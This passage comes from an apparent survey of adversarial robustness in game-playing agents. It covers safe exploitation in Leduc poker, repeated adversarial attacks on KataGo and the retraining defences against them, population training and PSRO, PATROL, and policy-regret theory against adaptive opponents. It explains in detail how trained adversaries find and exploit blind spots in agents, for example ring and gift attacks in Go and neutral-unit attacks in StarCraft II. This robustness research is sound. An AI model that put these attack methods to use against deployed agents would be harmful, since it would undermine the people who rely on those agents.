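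The agent played Leduc poker with a limit of 0.15 chips per hand. Against 24 flawed opponents, it gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand over minimax play in the last fifth of 800-hand sessions. Another agent used the same opponent model but played a best response to it half the time. It gained slightly more, 0.227 chips per hand, but its exploitability reached 2.04.

Li and Huang also tested the agent against an opponent that showed an obvious weakness, then switched to a best response once the agent began exploiting it. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand, while a version without the limit lost 1.25. In 36,000 hands against adaptive opponents in three small games, the agent's expected loss never exceeded the calculated bound by more than the solver's numerical tolerance.

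However, the agent's caution limited its average gain to less than a fifth of the 1.169 chips that a best response would have won, because small deviations spread over many decisions are hard to confirm. It began exploiting only one of the 12 opponents of that kind within 800 hands, and seven within 5,000. The guarantee is also weaker than the one for risking past gains, because a limit of 0.15 chips per hand allows an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands, even if the opponent never makes a mistake. The check took 0.003 seconds in Leduc, but it is practical only in games small enough to calculate an exact best response quickly.

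*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limits how far an agent can depart from a frozen strategy over a whole session. It measures each departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how much two sets of probabilities differ, and subtracts it from a budget that is never refilled. Before using any of the budget, the agent estimates how much it could lose by departing now and how much it might gain by using the budget later. If the opponent's recent play differs too much from its earlier play, the agent returns to the frozen strategy.

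In Leduc poker, this raised the agent's expected payoff by 0.072 against weak opponents and lowered it by 0.013 against the worst opponent in the evaluation. The agent took 78% of valuable opportunities late in a session, compared with 63% for a version that ignored the future value of its budget. The budget limits changes in behaviour, whereas Li and Huang's check limits losses directly.

### Exploiting mistakes beyond the search limit

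Milec and colleagues' 2021 method assumes that the opponent plays perfectly after the search stops, so it cannot plan to exploit later mistakes. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) removes this restriction with a method called ABD. As in a restricted Nash response, the agent considers two copies of the game, one with an opponent who follows the model and one with an opponent who is free to adapt. At the search limit, the agent chooses from a set of continuations in both copies. The free opponent also chooses, while the other keeps following the model.

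A small game of Battleships shows the difference. Each player hides one ship in a two-by-two grid, and the opponent always shoots at the top-left square last. The agent should hide its ship there, but a search that covers only ship placement does not reach the opponent's mistake. The older method earned 0.25, the value of the game, until its search included three of the opponent's moves, while ABD earned the maximum of 1 when its search included just one.

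In Leduc poker, ABD earned 2.3 against an opponent that was passive in the first betting round and aggressive in the second, while the older method earned 1. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, ABD earned only slightly more than the older method, 2.54 compared with 2.48. ABD also found the right place for a ship in a five-by-five version of Battleships with more than 10⁵⁰ possible histories. In all these tests the agent relied completely on its model of the opponent (p = 1), so the results show how well it exploits opponents when it has no protection against being exploited itself.

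Milec and colleagues prove that ABD produces an exact restricted Nash response if the sets of continuations include every deterministic strategy worth considering. Even a medium-sized Battleships game has about 10²⁵ such strategies. With only two continuations for the agent in Leduc, ABD could not find an unexploitable strategy at any value of p. ABD also needs a model of the opponent in advance, so it does not solve the problem of learning that model safely.

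### Where the guarantee stops

The agent can only play strategies that its representation can express. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, the agent that cannot see the lamp can still protect itself against adaptation, but its representation limits it to a lower value. Search during play can help if it uses the full situation rather than the frozen representation.

In large games, the guarantee depends on how accurate the approximation is. Local best response exposed large weaknesses in Slumbot, whose strategy comes from a simplified version of no-limit hold'em. Milec and colleagues' 2021 search method also won 1.77 big blinds per hand against a later version of Slumbot's strategy when given that version as its model.

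With more than two players, a strategy that belongs to an equilibrium may not be safe. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and any player who differs from the other two pays each of them a point. If everyone always shows heads, nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium worth 0 to each player. But if the other two both switch to tails, an agent that keeps showing heads loses two points every round. The best result it can guarantee is an average loss of one point per round, which it gets by tossing a coin.

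If players share some interests, minimax play can be needlessly pessimistic. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each earns 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. The minimax strategy is to choose a side at random, which guarantees an average of 0.5, but a driver who always keeps left earns 1 once the other adapts. Ganzfried (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, accordingly finds no compelling theoretical case for equilibrium play outside two-player zero-sum games.

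An agent can still limit its risk in such games. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini propose a method that weighs the agent's confidence in its prediction of the other player against a chosen safety margin. The margin protects the agent's worst-case payoff, which may be far below what the players could get by cooperating.

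## Does retraining against known attacks make an agent robust?

Nobody can compute a minimax strategy for Go or simulated wrestling, so developers of such agents usually use adversarial training instead. They find an attack that beats the agent and train the agent against it until the attack stops working. This normally changes the agent's whole network, including its representation, so in principle it can repair both policy failures and representation failures. Testing whether the retrained agent is robust requires training a new adversary against it.

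### Retraining against a single adversary

After retraining, Gleave and colleagues' simulated robots could resist the original adversary but not new ones. Czempin and Gleave (2022) point out in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that the retrained robots also did worse against their original, ordinary opponents.

Retraining an agent against known attacks can make it much worse at ordinary play. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked agents in the video game StarCraft II with neutral units, which take no part in the fight but can disturb it. One team of agents won none of its games under attack. After retraining against the same adversaries, it won 80%, but its win rate in games without the attack fell from 95% to 35%. The retraining had not converged, so a better run might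 have caused a smaller drop.

Some methods try to limit this damage. Czempin and Gleave describe one for self-driving cars, which trains the driving policy against several adversaries at once and penalizes it for moving too far from the original policy.

### Ring positions in KataGo's training

Go looks like an easier case. The game is zero-sum, so playing safely against adversaries need not conflict with playing well against anyone else. An adversary can only make legal moves, and people can easily teach a novice to defend against the cyclic attack. In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions based on that attack. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other ring positions.

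The old attack largely stopped working. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack's project website, the May 2023 KataGo network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this network, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

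Tom Tseng and colleagues continued these tests in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, using networks that had trained on ring positions for more than twice as long. The original adversary never beat the defended program, but fine-tuning it (training it further from its existing weights) with 8% of the compute spent on the defence raised its win rate to 92%. The paper's introduction omits how much search KataGo used for that figure, and the amount of search greatly affects the win rate. Against KataGo's December 2023 network, a fine-tuned cyclic adversary won 65% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits and 27% when it used 65,536.

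Tseng and colleagues also found the "gift attack", which does not involve rings. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move, and a group of the adversary's stones that was as good as dead survives. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it worked much less well when KataGo searched more. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Wu later found that older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions, so the training on rings probably did not create this weakness.

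In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then used 293 V100 days to fine-tune another cyclic adversary, under 1% of the compute used for KataGo by then. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 by building a larger, oblong ring. Against the December network, it won 35% of games at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained to beat that network won 27%. The weakness therefore predated the latest patch, and the earlier adversary had not found it.

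People can use the new attacks too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, beat the December network at 4,096 visits with the larger ring after only two failed attempts, according to the website's page *Positional adversarial training*. The earlier cyclic attack was harder to copy, and Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to make it work at 512 visits. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo barely searched.

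### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next automated the cycle of defense and attack, starting from the undefended KataGo network of 2022. In each of nine rounds, they first trained KataGo, which played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary against the new KataGo.

Retraining an agent against each new adversary may never produce a stable strategy. Suppose an agent always plays rock, and an adversary learns to play paper. The agent retrains to play scissors, the next adversary learns rock, the agent switches to paper, the adversary switches to scissors, and the agent returns to rock. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that alternating retraining is not guaranteed to converge, even in simple zero-sum games.

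KataGo avoided this cycling. Its training data kept games from all the earlier rounds, and with at least 16 visits each version could usually beat every adversary from previous rounds. But new adversaries kept beating it. The last one, which no version of KataGo had trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training that adversary took 26% as much compute as training the defended program, counting the compute spent on earlier adversaries as part of the defence.

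Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries separately, without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits. The first adversary leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture while KataGo builds a ring with gaps in it. The gaps are normally harmless, because if the opponent plays on one side of the connection, KataGo can play on the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to cut it at one of the gaps. KataGo could save the ring by capturing one of the exposed stones, but it fills the gap instead, which uses up its own last liberty, and loses the whole ring on the next move.

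The hardened program is not safe even when it searches a lot. Despite the low win rates at 4,096 visits, the last adversary won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. Attack training in Go is erratic, so a stalled run is weak evidence of a good defence. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred V100 days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo at high search. The adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they trained against, and the defence could have looked successful if the experiment had stopped there, but the last adversary beat all of those versions.

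The hardened program also became weaker at ordinary Go. It lost 66% of its games against the undefended network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits.

### A different kind of network

If large rings are too big for a convolutional network to judge, a vision transformer might do better because it can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch for 563 V100 days, using only self-play. According to the website's page *Vision transformer*, it won two of three games against Go professionals.

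The original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer-based Go program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The fine-tuning took about 410 V100 days, less than the transformer's own training, but the adversary had already trained for 2,223 days against KataGo. We can therefore infer little from this result about how much compute it would take to find the weakness in a transformer from scratch.

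Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might still do better. They also mention another team's hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network, which handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable.

### What the defences achieved

The table shows the percentage of games each new adversary won, by the number of visits the defended program used per move. A dash means the main results do not include that combination.

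| Defended program | New attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91 | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic attack | – | 65 | 27 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | – | 59 | 42 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with gaps | 81 | 4 | – |
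| KataGo after nine rounds | Other separately trained attack | 91 | 5 | – |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic attack | – | – | 78 |

The original attack won 97% of games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits, and none of the new attacks on KataGo was as strong. The adversary behind the 65% and 27% figures built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the defence left it fewer options.

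Protecting against any one fixed attack also took little compute. Over the nine rounds, retraining KataGo took 282 V100 days, about 1% of the compute used to train the undefended network, while training the adversaries took 5,114 V100 days. Adversarial training can be worthwhile for a developer who expects opponents to reuse a published attack.

Retraining gave less protection against an opponent who could train a new attack. At a low search setting of 256 visits, one of the separately trained adversaries was winning over 60% of games against the hardened program after 500 V100 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat undefended KataGo. More search made the later attacks harder to train, but against the strongest ones it helped the defended programs less than it would have helped them against a fixed copy of themselves.

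### Why did retraining not generalise?

The transformer's defeats suggest that convolution alone does not explain the weakness. Wu suspected that the network had learned a shortcut that counts a ring's liberties more than once. That is still possible, since a transformer could learn the same shortcut from the same kind of games.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. Training only against an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way gives a program little incentive to explore, and the program may settle on a way of judging groups that works only in those games. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same research group, suggests that self-play may reinforce predictable patterns. But the case for self-play rests on ruling out other causes, because the experiments did not include a Go program trained another way. Self-play also explains how the weakness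 arose better than why it survived retraining, since the retrained programs encountered many rings.

The retrained agents may have seen too few kinds of attack. All nine adversaries in the series captured rings, and each one started from its predecessor. They differed in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A person who can stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo had to learn the variations more or less one by one. Training on a large enough collection of attacks might teach it the general rule, but finding attacks took 18 times as much compute in these experiments as learning to resist them. Nobody knows how large the collection would have to be, and the gift attack shows that it would have to include attacks that don't capture rings.

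Tseng and colleagues say that the programs fail to represent cyclic shapes. This claim goes further than their evidence, which consists of games, and it fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' finding that certain activations change when a ring is broken. A safer claim is that the programs have not learned a reliable test for whether a ring is in danger.

Retraining the whole network is the control in the test for telling policy failure from representation failure. Here the control failed, so the results cannot show whether a new policy on KataGo's old representation would have done any worse. They do show that unfreezing the representation is not enough to make the agent robust. The new training games also have to teach the missing distinction in a form that carries over to the next attack.

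### Have later versions of KataGo faced new attacks?

The May 2024 network was the last of its size that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but testing them would have required extra work on the attack software. An April 2026 announcement on the KataGo training website describes another large network as very strong.

No published adversary appears to have been trained against any of these larger networks, so whether they still have the cyclic weakness is unknown. Shin Jin-seo's win in July 2026 does not settle the question, because Shin did not try to set up a ring. Earlier results give some reason to doubt that the larger networks are free of the weakness, since the networks of May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 each resisted the attacks they had trained on but lost to the next one.

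### Training against many opponents

If the problem is a lack of variety, an agent could train against a population of opponents from the start. Czempin and Gleave tested this in two small games. They trained one main agent against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights, alternating between training the agent and training its opponents. Every player received the same amount of training, so the total was n + 1 times the main agent's.

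In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Agents trained by ordinary self-play for 25 million steps lost to new adversaries that had trained for fewer than 15 million steps on average. Adversaries needed almost twice as long to beat agents trained with a population of 80, but this defence required about 80 times as much computation. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents.

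Retraining worked better in the other game, Simple Push. One player has to work out which of two landmarks is the real target by watching an opponent who knows. No adversary beat the self-play agents in this game until Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which the players could send each other one of 50 symbols. The symbols had no effect on the game, and an ideal player would ignore them. As with the contorted blocker that made the runner fall over, an adversary could win by controlling an input that should not have mattered. Training against two opponents removed most of this weakness, and training against 16 worked no better. An adversary then had to train for at least as long as the agent to come out ahead, and its advantage was small even after training twice as long.

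Czempin and Gleave suggest that how large a population an agent needs depends more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on how many situations it contains. If so, a complicated video game with few broad strategies might need only a small population. In Go, it is hard to say what counts as a separate strategy, given how KataGo responded to small changes in the ring.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a more systematic way to choose the opponents. The method keeps a pool of strategies for each player, computes the equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies, and trains a best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy. It adds that response to the pool and repeats the process. In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool starts with only rock, the first best response is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the next best response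 is scissors. Once the pool contains all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each equally often, which no opponent can exploit, whereas alternating retraining cycles through the same three moves without ever learning to mix them.

Until the pool contains every strategy that matters, its equilibrium can be as exploitable as any single member. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium of a pool containing only rock and paper is to always play paper, which is as exploitable as always playing rock. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) found signs of this problem in a game on a street map, where a similar procedure adjusted what each player could observe. Each new attacking strategy at first received more weight in the equilibrium than any older one, which suggests that the defence had specialised in the attackers already in the pool. The defence eventually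 prevented every capture by attackers in the pool, but this does not measure how it would perform against others.

Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO as a possible way to find and train away weaknesses like the cyclic one. They also suggest the method behind DeepNash, a Stratego program that approximates equilibrium play, but they tested neither in Go. Samvelyan describes MAESTRO, a method that picks both the opponent and the environment so that the agent meets difficult combinations of the two.

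Outside zero-sum games, an adversary used in training can make its partner fail by ruining the task for both. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that several standard forms of adversarial training failed in this way, while versions that required the adversary to behave rationally produced agents that scored well against newly trained attacks. For language models, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) found that training an attacker and a defender together made adaptive attacks succeed much less often, though some still worked.

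### PATROL and the limits of its guarantee

Guo and colleagues designed PATROL to train agents toward an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, where no adversary can do better against the agent than its training opponent already does. PATROL trains several policies for each player (two in the main experiments) and repeatedly improves each one against the strongest of the other player's policies. Guo and colleagues prove that it approaches an equilibrium as training continues, under conditions that include a smooth estimate of the game's value. The theorem does not establish how close a particular agent is to equilibrium when its training stops.

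PATROL was first tested on seven small games with known solutions, including matching pennies. It found the equilibrium in all of them, while each of the other methods settled on a stable strategy in at most five of 14 cases (two players in each of seven games). In the next tests, new adversaries were trained against agents in six larger games, including StarCraft II and the robot games that Gleave and colleagues had used. Some adversaries were rewarded only for winning, and others also for changing the victim's actions.

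On average, neither kind of adversary did better against a PATROL agent than the agent's training opponent had, whereas adversaries did outperform the training opponents of self-play agents. The adversaries trained against PATROL also stopped behaving strangely, which suggests they no longer relied on an obvious blind spot. In sumo with four-legged robots, the methods differed little. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how good the new adversaries were, and the stalled attacks on KataGo show that a failed attack can be misleading evidence of robustness.

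The guaranteed win rate can also be low. In the runner-and-blocker game, one side's PATROL agent won only 24% of games against its own training opponent, so its guaranteed win rate could not exceed 24% even if the guarantee held perfectly. The proof does not cover turn-based games such as Go.

Peng and colleagues tested PATROL in 2025 on a StarCraft II map with one unit on each side and neutral units as adversaries. Without a defence, the victim won 4% of games under attack. With PATROL, it won 82% under attack and 98% when nobody attacked. Peng and colleagues then changed the density of adversaries and retrained them, and the PATROL agent's win rate under attack fell to 38%. The theorem assumes two players with directly opposed interests, so this result does not contradict it. But people who deploy an agent cannot always ensure that an attacker will keep to the game the proof covers.

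## Can an agent keep learning while its opponent learns from it?

Developers usually retrain an agent between matches. An agent that learned during a match could respond to a new attack immediately, but every change in its play would also give the opponent something new to react to. The usual measure of success in online learning doesn't account for the opponent's reactions, so theorists have had to replace it.

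### Why ordinary regret misleads

Regret is the gap between an agent's result and the result of the best alternative. Suppose an agent plays T rounds and chooses action X_t in round t. Following Arora and colleagues (2012), write f_t for its loss in that round, which may depend on everything the agent has done so far. Ordinary regret, also called external regret, compares the agent with a fixed action y:

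ordinary regret = E[Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t)] − min over y of E[Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y)]

Here y replaces only the current action in each round, so the adversary still reacts to what the agent really did before. This could never happen in a real match. Policy regret lets the adversary react to y as well:

policy regret = E[Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t)] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

The difference shows up in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018) use in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, the agent receives:

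| Agent plays | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −3 |
| Defect | 0 | −2 |

Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous move. An agent that defects for 100 rounds gets 0 in the first round and −2 in each of the other 99, for a total of −198. If the opponent's moves had stayed the same, cooperating would have lowered the agent's score by one point in every round, so its ordinary regret is 0. But if the agent had always cooperated, the opponent would have cooperated too, and the agent's total would have been −100. Its policy regret is therefore 98 and grows by 1 with every further round.

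No strategy keeps both ordinary regret and policy regret low in this game. Each round of cooperation adds 1 to ordinary regret, and each round of defection except the last adds 1 to policy regret. A learner with low ordinary regret must therefore end up defecting almost all the time. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that, against some adversaries, no learner can keep both kinds of regret low. They also prove that this conflict disappears if both players use learning methods that have low ordinary regret and respond only slightly to the last few moves. Tit-for-tat does not qualify, because its next move depends entirely on the agent's last one.

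In two-player zero-sum games, an agent whose ordinary regret per round shrinks to zero is still safe in the sense that it earns at least the minimax value on average in the long run, even against an adaptive opponent. This is because, whatever moves the opponent has made, some fixed action would have earned at least that value against them on average.

Policy regret also has a limitation, because it depends on which alternative policies we allow. Against the opponent in matching pennies who shows the opposite of the agent's last move, always showing heads and always showing tails do equally badly. If we allow only these two policies, an agent that always shows heads has no policy regret, even though alternating would win every round after the first. Likewise, if we allow only policies that use the agent's own representation, policy regret cannot reveal a representation failure.

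*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* compares the agent with alternative strategies that can react to the history of play. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both use tit-for-tat earn 0.6 each per round, while two who always defect earn 0.2 each. The tit-for-tat players' regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds under the ordinary measure, but becomes negligible per round under the new one.

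### An opponent that never forgives

No learning method can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues proved this in 2012 with an adversary that looks only at the agent's first move.

Suppose the agent has two actions and plays T rounds. Let y be the action it is more likely to play first, with probability p of at least one half. The adversary assigns a loss of 0 in the first round, then a loss of 1 in every later round if the agent played y first and 0 otherwise. The agent's expected loss is p(T − 1), but it would have lost nothing by always playing the other action. Its policy regret is therefore at least (T − 1)/2, or about 500 points in a match of 1,000 rounds. Its ordinary regret is 0, because both actions give the same loss in each round.

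Learning does not help against an adversary that never forgets, because the agent makes its only important choice before it has any information. Positive results therefore require an adversary that eventually forgets.

An opponent with a short memory can still react permanently to a single choice by the agent, as *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* points out. For example, an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma might cooperate only if both players cooperated in the previous round. If the agent defects once, the opponent defects in the next round, and its own defection then makes it defect in every later round. The results below exclude this case by assuming that the opponent's behaviour depends only on the agent's recent choices.

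### Holding each choice until the response settles

If the adversary remembers only the agent's last m actions, the agent can find out what an action is really worth by repeating it. Arora and colleagues' remedy turns any ordinary learning method into one with low policy regret:

1. Divide the match into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
2. At the start of each batch, let the learning method choose an action, and play that action for the whole batch.
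3. At the end, give the method a single number, the average loss over the batch.

Against tit-for-tat with batches of ten rounds, cooperating after a batch of defection earns −3 once and then −1 nine times, an average of −1.2, while defecting again averages −2. After a batch of cooperation, cooperating again averages −1 and defecting averages −1.8. Cooperation looks better in both cases, whereas in single rounds defection always looks better by one point.

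The cost of this method has three parts. If R(J) is the learning method's ordinary regret over J rounds, then

policy regret ≤ τ · R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

The first term arises because the method makes only T/τ decisions, each of which counts for τ rounds. The second term covers the first m rounds of each batch, when the adversary may still be reacting to the previous action. The third covers an incomplete batch at the end. Longer batches raise the first term and lower the second. For a method such as EXP3, whose ordinary regret grows as √J, the best batch length is proportional to T^(1/3).

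Arora and colleagues derived these rates:

| Type of choice | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|
| One of k actions | T^(1/2) | T^(2/3) |
| A point in a continuous range, with convex losses | T^(3/4) | T^(4/5) |
| The same, with linear losses | T^(2/3) | T^(3/4), or T^(2/3) if the agent knows m |
| A subset of items, with submodular losses | T^(2/3) | T^(3/4) |

Under all four rates, the loss per round shrinks towards zero, though sometimes slowly. With two actions and an adversary that remembers one move, the main term of the bound over T rounds is about 4.3 · T^(2/3). That is 43% of the largest possible loss in a match of 1,000 rounds and 4.3% in a match of a million. For choices among k actions, no algorithm can improve the growth rate. According to the 2018 paper, Dekel and colleagues showed in 2014 that T^(2/3) is unavoidable even if the adversary only imposes a penalty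 for switching actions.

Holding an action can lead to heavy losses in a zero-sum game. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies shows the opposite of the agent's last move. An agent that holds each choice for 100 rounds loses at least 99 of them, while tossing a coin would break even on average. The guarantee still holds, because always showing heads or always showing tails would have done just as badly. To protect the agent here, the list of choices has to include randomised or history-dependent policies, and the agent has to hold a whole policy instead of a single action.

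### Choosing among policies in Markov games

In the Markov games that Nguyen-Tang and Arora study, the agent picks a policy for each episode and the opponent responds to the agent's last m policies, including the current one. If the game is zero-sum and the opponent always plays a best response to the current policy, the best fixed policy is the minimax policy, so achieving low policy regret means learning to play minimax.

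The table covers games with S states, in which each episode lasts H steps and the agent has A actions to choose from:

| Opponent | Policy regret over T episodes |
|---|---|
| Unbounded memory | Proportional to T in the worst case |
| Bounded memory, response rule may change between episodes | At least about √(T · (SA)^H) in the worst case |
| Bounded memory, fixed response rule | At least about T or A^(HS), whichever is smaller, in the worst case |
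| Bounded memory, fixed and consistent response rule | At most about √T, times a factor that depends on the game |

The second bound grows exponentially with episode length, and it applies even to an opponent that ignores the agent and follows a schedule.

Fixing the response rule is not enough either. In a small game with five states, four steps and two actions, the agent has 2²⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies. An opponent with a fixed rule could reward one of them and punish all the others, even those that differ from it in a single move, so the agent might have to try them all. Seeing the opponent's policy after every episode would not help, because the agent still would not learn how the opponent responds to untried policies.

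This difficulty disappears if the opponent is consistent, meaning that its behaviour in a given state and step depends only on how the agent's recent policies act in that same state and step. In the small game, the agent then has only 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 responses to learn, at least if the opponent reacts only to the current policy. For opponents with longer memories, Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithm plays each policy for m − 1 episodes before recording data, and gradually discards policies that look too weak. Its bound also gets worse if the agent can reach some situations only rarely.

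Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested opponent has reason to be consistent, but this is doubtful for an opponent that plans ahead. Suppose the opponent's first move leads to one of two rooms, and the agent plays badly in the left one, so the opponent's best first move is to go left. If the agent improves its play only in the left room, the best first move may become going right, even though the agent's behaviour at the first step hasn't changed. An opponent that switches is not consistent. The adversary that steered KataGo towards rings many moves in advance was planning in this way. The theory allows small departures from consistency, but each adds a penalty that grows in proportion to T.

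### When the agent sees only part of the situation

In 2026 Arora extended these results to games in which both players see only signals of the true state. Instead of consistency, the paper assumes that a small change in the agent's policy changes the opponent's response only slightly. It also assumes that a few successive observations reveal enough about the state.

At each stage, the algorithm picks the policy that would do best under the most favourable model of the game and the opponent that fits the data so far. It plays that policy for m − 1 episodes without recording anything, so that the opponent's response can settle, and then for up to 2, 4, 8 or more episodes as the stages get longer. It ends a stage early if the new data contradict the model used to choose the policy. Arora proves that this check is necessary, because without it the algorithm can keep playing a policy chosen on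 poor information for a large share of the match.

Policy regret then grows as √T. Arora also shows that no algorithm can improve on that rate, even if the opponent never adapts and the agent sees the whole state. The rate is lower than the T^(2/3) rate for batches because the opponent's response rule never changes here. The agent can rely on what it learned earlier and change policy less often, so waiting for responses adds little regret.

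The result also covers opponents whose memory fades instead of ending abruptly. If the weight an opponent gives each past policy falls by 10% per episode, the agent should wait about 100 episodes after each policy change in a match of 10,000 episodes. If the opponent's memory lasts much longer, waiting can use up most of the match.

None of these algorithms is practical for large games. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's methods search through every policy, and Arora's method must solve a planning problem that is intractable in general, even when the agent knows the game completely. The theorems show how much information an agent needs, but an agent with that information might still be unable to compute what it should do.

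### How an opponent can exploit the learning rule

A learning rule is a fixed program, even though the behaviour it produces keeps changing. An opponent who knows the rule can therefore treat the learner like any other frozen agent. For instance, an opponent of FreqBot2 can count its own moves, predict FreqBot2's reply to the most frequent one, and beat that reply almost every round.

An adversary can sometimes steer what a randomized agent learns, even if it can't predict the agent's exact actions. EXP3 keeps a probability for each action and lowers it when the action does badly. Arora and colleagues (2012) describe an adversary that runs the same calculation and sets the loss for each action equal to its current probability. This pushes EXP3 towards choosing evenly among its k actions, and it loses about 1/k per round. If the agent had simply repeated one action, the adversary's copy of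 EXP3 would have lowered that action's probability, and the agent's losses would have become negligible.

An opponent can also build up a good record and then spend it. Suppose the agent always plays the action with the highest total so far, in a game with these payoffs:

| Agent plays | Opponent plays up: agent / opponent | Opponent plays down: agent / opponent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
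| B | −1 / −2 | 1 / −2 |
| C | 0 / −2 | 0 / 2 |

The opponent profits only when it plays down and the agent plays C. If it announced a fixed mix of up and down, it could not earn more than 0 on average. To profit from C, it would have to play down more than half the time, and the agent would then prefer B.

Now suppose the opponent plays up for 500 rounds and then down for 500. After the first half, the agent's totals are 50 for A, −500 for B and 0 for C. Once the opponent switches to down, A loses its lead within 50 rounds, but B's total takes the whole second half to catch up with C's. The agent therefore plays C for the last 450 rounds, and the opponent earns 900 points.

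The agent's ordinary regret is 0 because it earned nothing overall and no single action would have earned more over the whole match. Swap regret is stricter and does detect the mistake. It measures how much the agent would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Replacing C with B would have gained 450 points.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that this kind of exploitation works against a class of popular methods that rely on average past performance, including EXP3. In some games, the opponent can earn more per round than its Stackelberg value, which is what it would get by committing to the best fixed strategy and letting the agent respond. An agent with low swap regret limits the opponent to that value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) attributes the weakness to the agent's memory, which can keep its responses far from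 the best response for many rounds.

*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that no efficient method finds the most profitable plan against a learner in all games. This offers little protection in practice, since the opponent in the example needed only two phases and no complicated calculation. The opponent may also have help working out the learning rule. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies opponents who receive advice about it.

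### Modelling the opponent as a learner

An agent may be able to exploit its opponent's learning by predicting how the opponent learns. Gallego and colleagues do this with levels of reasoning. A level-1 agent predicts the opponent's next move from the frequencies of its past moves. A level-2 agent assumes the opponent is a level-1 learner, simulates that learner's prediction of the agent's next move, and chooses its own move accordingly.

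The level-1 and level-2 agents were tested in a game where the agent chooses between two boxes and gains or loses 50 points. The adversary keeps a running estimate of how often the agent picks each box and puts the reward in the one it picks less. An ordinary Q-learning agent lost points. A level-1 agent that gave most weight to about the last five moves settled at an average of 0. The level-2 agent gained points, even though the adversary did not learn quite as the agent assumed.

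Results in a second game, Chicken, followed the same pattern. A learning opponent called WoLF-PHC exploited a level-1 agent but lost to a level-2 agent. These agents needed thousands of rounds to learn, so an opponent could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

A good model of the opponent cannot make up for missing history. Against tit-for-tat, a level-1 agent with no memory ended up in mutual defection, while one that remembered the previous round learned to cooperate.

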